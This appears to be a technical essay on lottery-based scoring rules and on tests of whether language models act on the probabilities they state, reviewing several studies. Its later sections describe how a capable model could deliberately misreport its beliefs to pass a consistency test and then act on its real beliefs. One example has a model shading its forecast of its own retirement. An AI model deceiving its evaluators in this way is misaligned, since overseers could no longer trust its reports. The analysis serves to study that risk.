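The protection extends to training on the worst half of outcomes, which would otherwise teach a model to report 0.5 for every probability between 0.25 and 0.75. With zero-or-one rewards and a chance q of getting 0, the average over the worst half is 1 − 2q as long as q is below one half. The honest report is best because it minimises q. If training used only the worst tenth, every report would score the same at p = 0.75. Even an honest report earns 0 in 18.75% of cases, so the worst tenth is all zeros whatever the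 model reports.

The draw has to determine the whole reward. If a developer adds a separate point for a correct answer, as in the reward of Damani and colleagues, the total can be 0, 1 or 2, and a curved f distorts the report again. With f(R) = −exp(−R), a model that is right 75% of the time would learn to report about 52% confidence. The developer can avoid this by adding the correctness point to the score before the draw, rescaling the sum to lie between 0 and 1, and using the result as the chance of a reward of 1.

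The disadvantage of paying in chances is that it adds noise. When the true probability is 0.75, a report of 0.75 scores better than one of 0.65 by an average of 0.01 under either reward. Bringing the standard error down to half that difference takes about 300 comparisons on shared outcomes with the quadratic score itself, but about 10,000 with separate zero-or-one draws. If nothing in the pipeline transforms the reward nonlinearly, the developer gains nothing from accepting the extra noise.

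### Dividing by the group's spread

Zero-or-one rewards do not fully protect against group normalisation, because the divisor depends on the outcome that the forecasts in the group share. Dividing by it pushes forecasts all the way to 0 or 1 under the ordinary quadratic score, but they stop short of that with zero-or-one rewards because the random draw adds some spread to the rewards.

Suppose the forecasts in a very large group all lie close to m and each gets its own draw. The standard deviation of the rewards is (1 − m)√[m(2 − m)] if the event happens and m√(1 − m²) if it does not. Raising a forecast slightly changes its chance of a reward at the rate 2(1 − m) in the first case and −2m in the second. After the division, the two effects balance when

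p/√[m(2 − m)] = (1 − p)/√(1 − m²).

For p = 0.75, this gives 8m² + 2m − 9 = 0, so m ≈ 0.94. The same calculation gives m ≈ 0.76 for p = 0.6 and m = 0.5 for p = 0.5.

The distortion is smaller in groups of realistic size, where the standard deviation varies with the draws. For p = 0.75, the forecasts settle at about 0.80 in groups of eight and 0.89 in groups of 64. In groups of two or three, there is no distortion.

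Leaving out the division is simpler, but a developer who wants to keep it can remove the distortion by using one random number for the whole group. Suppose two forecasts of the same event are a and b, with b higher. They get different rewards only if the random number falls between their squared errors. If the event happens, this has probability (b − a)(2 − a − b), and b gets the reward. If it does not happen, the probability is (b − a)(a + b), and a gets the reward. Weighting these by p and 1 − p shows that b wins more often exactly when p is above the midpoint between a and b, which is when b is closer to p. The division changes how much a win counts, but by the same factor in both outcomes. The same argument applies to each gap between neighbouring forecasts in a larger group. Sharing the number also reduces the noise, so the earlier example needs about 3,200 comparisons instead of about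 10,000.

### Promising a prize to a model

A lottery is most useful when a developer promises a model a real payment and does not know the model's risk attitude. The earlier AI with α = 0.01 per dollar would report a belief of 0.75 as 0.55 if a quadratic rule paid it up to $1,000. If the rule instead set its chance of winning $1,000, it would report 0.75.

The developer can therefore offer a larger prize without distorting the report. With a $100 prize, a report 0.1 away from its belief is as bad for this AI as losing about $1.30 for certain, compared with one cent under a quadratic rule that pays up to $1. If the AI valued sounding confident at one cent for each extra 0.1 of reported confidence, the lottery would keep its report within 0.001 of its belief. Much larger prizes add little, because an AI this cautious barely values money beyond a few hundred dollars. Even with an unlimited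 prize, an error of 0.1 would be only as bad as losing $5.20.

Splitting the prize into many small ones that depend on the same fact stops the method from working. If the AI answers 1,000 versions of one question, each with its own $1 lottery, the luck of the draws averages out. Its total winnings will be close to $1,000 times the quadratic score, which is the original money payment, so its report falls back to about 0.55. Picking one question at random and holding one lottery for the full amount avoids the problem.

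Current models may be better than people at combining the two chances, since the newest ones tend to calculate expected values. A developer could test this by giving a model the eleven pairs of tickets from Pittsburgh, with a stated chance for each colour, and checking whether it picks the best pair. The developer could also ask the model for reports on urns with known chances, with and without the table of winning chances, to see whether the table makes the reports worse.

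The model must also prefer winning the prize to not winning it. If it is indifferent, the lottery gives it no reason to choose one report over another. If it prefers not to win, its best report is the one that minimizes its chance of winning. With a belief of 0.75, it would report 0, which cuts the chance to 25%. This could happen with a prize such as more independence from human review, which Claude Opus 5 turned down in one scenario. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every question about tokens for itself, so it might also refuse a lottery for tokens.

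Finally, the model has to trust the draw and expect payment. A developer who draws the random number privately could announce whichever number lets her keep the prize. She could instead commit to a public source of random numbers that appears after the report. But a model usually cannot check this during a conversation, which may be over before the draw happens. It would have to trust the promise based on what it has learned about the developer, such as a record of paying earlier prizes.

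As with payment in money, a model's doubt about whether the developer will honour a win only weakens the incentive if it depends on neither the report nor the outcome, but doubt that depends on the outcome distorts the report. Suppose the model believes its answer has a 75% chance of being right, and expects the developer to honour a win every time if the answer is right but only half the time if it is wrong. The odds it uses to choose its report then double from 3:1 to 6:1, so it reports 86% instead of 75%.

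## Testing whether a stated probability is the one the model acts on

A lottery payment makes a forecaster's risk attitude irrelevant, but only if the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens. Suppose a developer asks a model how likely it is to be retired next month, and rewards the forecast with a lottery for computing time. If the model has no use for computing time after retirement, the prize has value to it only if it is not retired, so its best report is 0, whatever it believes.

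### When the prize is worth more in one outcome

Let the prize be worth v₁ to the forecaster if the event happens and v₀ if it does not. With belief p, she chooses the report r that maximises

p v₁ S(r, 1) + (1 − p) v₀ S(r, 0).

Apart from a constant factor, this is the expected score of someone whose belief is

p v₁/[p v₁ + (1 − p) v₀].

Because the rule is proper, she reports that number. If the prize is worth twice as much to her when the event happens, she reports a belief of 0.5 as 0.67.

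We cannot determine the forecaster's probability by watching her other choices. She values any option at p times its utility if the event happens plus 1 − p times its utility if it does not. If we double all her utilities for when the event happens and halve the odds she assigns to it, her ranking of the options stays the same. A forecaster who believes 1/2 and values everything twice as much if the event happens therefore accepts the same bets as one who believes 2/3 and values everything equally in both cases.

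The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra state this conclusion in the title of their 1996 paper, *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities*. Karni's *Probabilities and Beliefs* (1996) applies the point to the classic theories of Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, which define a person's probabilities by her choices. These theories tacitly assume that utility does not depend on which event occurs, but their axioms do not imply this, so the probabilities they derive may not match the person's beliefs.

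Outside stakes can create the same problem even when the forecaster values money in the ordinary way. De Finetti suggested keeping the stakes small enough that the curvature of utility doesn't matter, but Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler (1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 2012) showed that the rest of the forecaster's fortune must also be independent of the event. For example, suppose an employee with CARA utility and α = 0.01 per dollar gets a $100 bonus if a product ships on time. An employee who believes this has a probability of 0.75 would report 0.52 under a lottery, even if the prize were one cent.

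The economist Robin Hanson replied that we usually want the information behind a forecaster's belief, not the belief itself. In his scheme, forecasters play an insurance game before they learn anything relevant, starting from a prior probability that everyone knows. In equilibrium, they treat lottery tickets as if the known prior were their own belief and the prize were worth the same in every event. Suppose the prior is 50%, and a forecaster then finds evidence that is three times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. The evidence raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, so she reports 75%, even if she privately started at 40% or values the prize more in one outcome.

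This works only if someone can offer the forecaster insurance before she has her information. A language model acquires most of its information in training, before anyone can make it such an offer. The scheme might still work for evidence that a developer supplies later, such as a patient's test results.

### A test that leaves the utility function open

In the study first posted as *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin and colleagues set a more modest goal. They assume nothing about what the model values, so its utilities may depend on the outcome in any way. They ask the model for a probability in one conversation and for a decision about the same case in another. Then they check whether a rational agent who believed the stated probabilities could make those decisions. The agent may choose with some randomness, as people do. For such an agent to exist, two conditions must hold, which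 we can call sufficiency and monotonicity.

A stated probability is sufficient if, once we know it, also knowing the model's decision doesn't help us predict the outcome. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a 60% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses the disease in 100 of them and rules it out in the other 100. If 60 patients in each group are ill, the stated probability is sufficient. If 75 in the first group and 45 in the second are ill, it is still perfectly calibrated, but the model's decisions used information that the 60% left out. Yamin and colleagues prove that probability weighting and loss aversion cannot explain such a failure of sufficiency, provided they affect decisions only through the model's belief.

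Monotonicity means that decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. The difference in expected utility between actions a and b is

p[u(a, 1) − u(b, 1)] + (1 − p)[u(a, 0) − u(b, 0)],

where u(a, 1) is the utility of action a if the patient is ill and u(a, 0) its utility if the patient is healthy. This is a straight line in p, so when there are only two actions, a higher probability can make one of them steadily more attractive but cannot favour it, then disfavour it, then favour it again.

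With three or more actions, the researchers score each action by how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. The average score of the model's choices must not fall as its stated probability of illness rises. Since the model's utilities are unknown, the test searches for the scores that best fit its choices.

An agent that believes the stated probabilities must satisfy both conditions. Yamin and colleagues also prove the converse, by constructing an agent that believes the stated probabilities and picks each action exactly as often as the model does at each probability. Monotonicity guarantees that some utility function makes these choices rational, and sufficiency guarantees that the agent's decisions are related to the actual outcomes in the same way as the model's. An observer who sees only probabilities, decisions and outcomes therefore cannot tell the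 model from this agent. No further test on the same data could show that the model doesn't believe its stated probabilities without assuming something about its utilities.

### Decisions about patients

The researchers applied the test to four medical tasks. Two used real records, on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two used a specialist's statistical models of fever and crying in children. The researchers sampled 200 cases per task and asked about each case five times. The language models tested were GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each gave the probability of the condition and, separately, diagnosed it, ruled it out or deferred.

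Sufficiency failed in all 16 model-task pairings, as measured by how much information the decision and the outcome still shared once the stated probability was known. To see how much this matters, the researchers predicted each outcome from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error, averaged over the four tasks. The last two columns show how much the stated probabilities varied when the researchers repeated the plain prompt, and how far they differed when the prompt said that answers would be scored by squared error.

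| Model | Reduction in prediction error | Spread between repeats | Difference with announced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The failures varied in size. Knowing the decision reduced the error by about 30% for Llama on the diabetes task but made no difference for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on the same task. The reduction was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 pairings. So the stated probabilities left out some information, but for the stronger models that information was usually of little use for predicting the outcome.

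The evidence for monotonicity was stronger. In 9 pairings, decisions shifted strictly in one direction as the stated probability rose. Six more, including all four on diabetes, were compatible with either a flat or a rising relationship. The only clear violation was Llama on the fever task.

Sufficiency can fail even when a model isn't hiding what it believes. Suppose it believes the probability is 30% for some patients and 70% for others, but sometimes writes 50% for both. Its diagnoses will then reveal which group each patient marked 50% belongs to. Random variation or rounding could cause this. The models' stated probabilities for the same patient typically varied by about 10 percentage points between repeats, so some failure was to be expected even from honest reports.

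Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not repair the failures. This makes sense because recalibration changes the probabilities but cannot distinguish between patients who were given the same one.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. For example, the overall chance of disease a model gives a patient should equal the average of its chances of disease after each possible test result, weighted by how likely it considers each result. The models usually violated this rule by much more than a simple statistical predictor did, and those that did well on the decision tests were not reliably more consistent. Similarly, *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) found that the sum of Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities for a claim and its negation differed from 1 by 0.12 on average. A model can act on the probabilities it states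 even when they contradict one another, so such errors do not show that it misreports them.

### Telling the model that a score is coming

The small differences for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 could mean that these models ignored the announcement or that they were already reporting their beliefs. The comparison would also have missed a small change, because it measures the typical size of the differences, and random variation already accounts for about 0.10. If the announcement had moved every report by a further 0.03, the typical difference would have risen only to about 0.104. When recent models choose for themselves, their measured certainty equivalents imply shifts of at most about 0.03 for a belief of 0.75, so the result doesn't rule out the amount of hedging we would expect.

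For a more sensitive test, a researcher could use the same data to calculate how far the announcement moved reports towards 0.5 on average. Random variation largely cancels out over 1,000 pairs of reports. She should use some of the plain repeats to decide which side of 0.5 a case belongs on, and the others to measure the movement. Otherwise, reports that were extreme by chance would seem to move towards the middle.

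Announcing an improper score, such as absolute error, would help to separate the two explanations. Absolute error rewards claims of certainty, so a model that responds to announced scores should report probabilities much closer to 0 or 1. If it doesn't, the scoring rule is probably not why its reports are accurate under squared error. The model may be ignoring the announcement, or it may report honestly whatever the score rewards. Yamin and colleagues include a prompt that announces absolute error, but the current version of their paper gives results only for squared error.

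Llama's reports differed by 0.22 between the two prompts. On diabetes they differed by 0.25, while repeating the plain prompt changed them by only 0.04. Unless the announcement somehow changed what Llama believed about the patients, at least one set of reports did not match its beliefs. The figures don't show which set, or whether the reports moved towards 0.5.

None of these prompts promised the model anything for a good score. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* acknowledges a similar weakness in its betting experiment, which gave the models very little reason to think its fictional coins mattered. The experiment also had only nine runs per condition, too few to detect a small effect of incentives.

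### Bets against the stated probability

If a model says an event has a 60% chance and a market prices it at 50%, the model should bet on the event. Risk aversion may make the bet smaller but cannot justify betting on the other side, as long as money is worth the same in both outcomes. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

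They first elicited each model's probability, either by asking for a number or by reading it from the model's next-word probabilities. They then showed the model the market's probability and asked it to place the bet that would maximise a stated utility function. With linear utility, the best bet stakes everything on the underpriced side. With logarithmic utility, a model whose probability is 60% when the market's is 50% should stake 20% of its money.

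Each model bet on the side its own probability favoured in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in a majority of cases. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bets than betting nothing would have been. Arithmetic was probably not the main problem, because most models bet correctly on artificial cases such as a fair coin. Better calibration did not reliably improve the bets.

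Each model mostly chose the same side under both utility functions, so the models seem to have followed some consistent rule that their stated probabilities do not capture. For example, they may have bet on whichever outcome they thought likelier, even when its price was too high. Some of the mismatch between their stated probabilities and their bets might instead reflect a reasonable change of belief, because the models saw the market price only when they bet and the prompt told them that the market was fair. But a sensible forecaster who moved her belief most of the way to the price would have little reason to prefer either side, so her choices would be close to random.

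Pal and colleagues also told the models their answers were wrong and checked whether the models defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. On a scale where 1 means they always did and −1 means the reverse, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, giving up its most confident answers most readily.

Newer models behave more consistently. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder test nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to versions of GPT-5.6. The models screen patients for kidney disease, spot the werewolf in a party game and predict the results of social-science experiments. Each model answered 16 separate prompts about each of 500 cases per domain. Three prompts asked for a probability or a rough likelihood, and the other 13 asked for decisions.

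Most of the decisions came in groups of three that should have the same answer. One prompt instructed the model to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least 33.3%. Another treated a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third offered a bet that won two points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise. For an agent that maximises its average payoff, the threshold is one third in all three.

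Smolin and Wilder then used some of the answers to infer a single number for the model's belief about each case, and used that number to predict the remaining answers. For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The stated probability alone provided more than 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together. Once the researchers accounted for the inferred belief, the most capable models' decisions carried little further information about the outcome. These results fit the idea that noise in single reports caused some of the failures in the medical study, though most of the models were also newer than those in that study.

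Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent threshold rule, though this gap had largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain the gap. An agent with CARA utility and θ = 0.1 per point would accept the two-to-one bet only above 37%, instead of 33%, and a bet that wins 19 points or loses one only above 11%, instead of 5%. Because the threshold rule involves no gamble, the gap between the two prompts could measure a model's risk attitude separately from its belief.

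Stated thresholds can also reveal some distorted reports that the test of Yamin and colleagues would miss. Suppose a model habitually reports probabilities as a forecaster with θ = 1 would under the quadratic score. It would report a belief of 33% as 39%, so if it were told to act at 33%, it would appear to act only at a stated 39%. The thresholds of the strongest model that the paper plots were close to the instructed ones. But the prompts asked the model to reason before it decided. If it wrote down an estimate with the same distortion and compared it with the threshold, the distortion would not show.

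### Beliefs that change during reasoning

A model's belief about a case can depend on the reasoning it happens to produce. Smolin and Wilder had DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 12B reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities given for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

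This complicates any test that asks for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, because the model may reach a different belief in each. If one conversation asks for both, the model can choose an action to match the number it gave. Smolin and Wilder avoid both problems by copying the same reasoning into separate conversations and asking a different question in each. One answer generally predicted another better when both followed the same reasoning.

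Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that in four models that answered without extended reasoning, stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct. The probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, once calibrated, were tied more closely to correctness. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern in their stated confidence.

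Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a measure of the model's readiness to commit. If that is right, the number may combine the model's belief with its attitude to mistakes. A model that is more reluctant to be wrong could state 60% where another with the same belief states 75%, even when no score or payment depends on the report. The model's decisions to abstain would then closely match its stated confidence, even though that number would not be its belief.

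### Reports that pass the test without being honest

The test of Yamin and colleagues cannot detect a distortion that gives different beliefs different reports and preserves their order. For example, a model might report a belief of 0.75 as 0.68 and shade all its other reports along the same curve. Each report still corresponds to exactly one belief, so the decision adds no information beyond the report, and decisions still shift in one direction as the report rises. If the model treats patients when its belief exceeds 0.75, it looks like an honest model with a threshold of 0.68. The test allows any utility function, so either threshold is acceptable.

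Even a model that always reported the opposite of its belief, stating 0.2 when it believed 0.8, could pass the test. An observer who took its reports at face value would have to conclude that the model prefers to treat healthy people. We can call that conclusion absurd only because we assume something about the model's preferences.

The test can catch distortions that merge different beliefs into one report. A pessimist who weights probabilities and reports 0.5 for a range of beliefs would fail if her decisions varied with her beliefs within that range. The test is therefore useful against vague or evasive answers, but it cannot detect the hedging that CARA utility produces under a scoring rule.

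Passing the test also doesn't rule out deliberate misreporting, as Yamin and colleagues point out. A sufficiently capable model could choose a false probability for each case and make every decision in the test as if it believed that number. Its reports and decisions would be fully consistent, but it could still act on its real belief after the test. Checking for sufficiency also requires known outcomes, so nobody can apply the full test to an open question, such as whether a new model will be safe to deploy.
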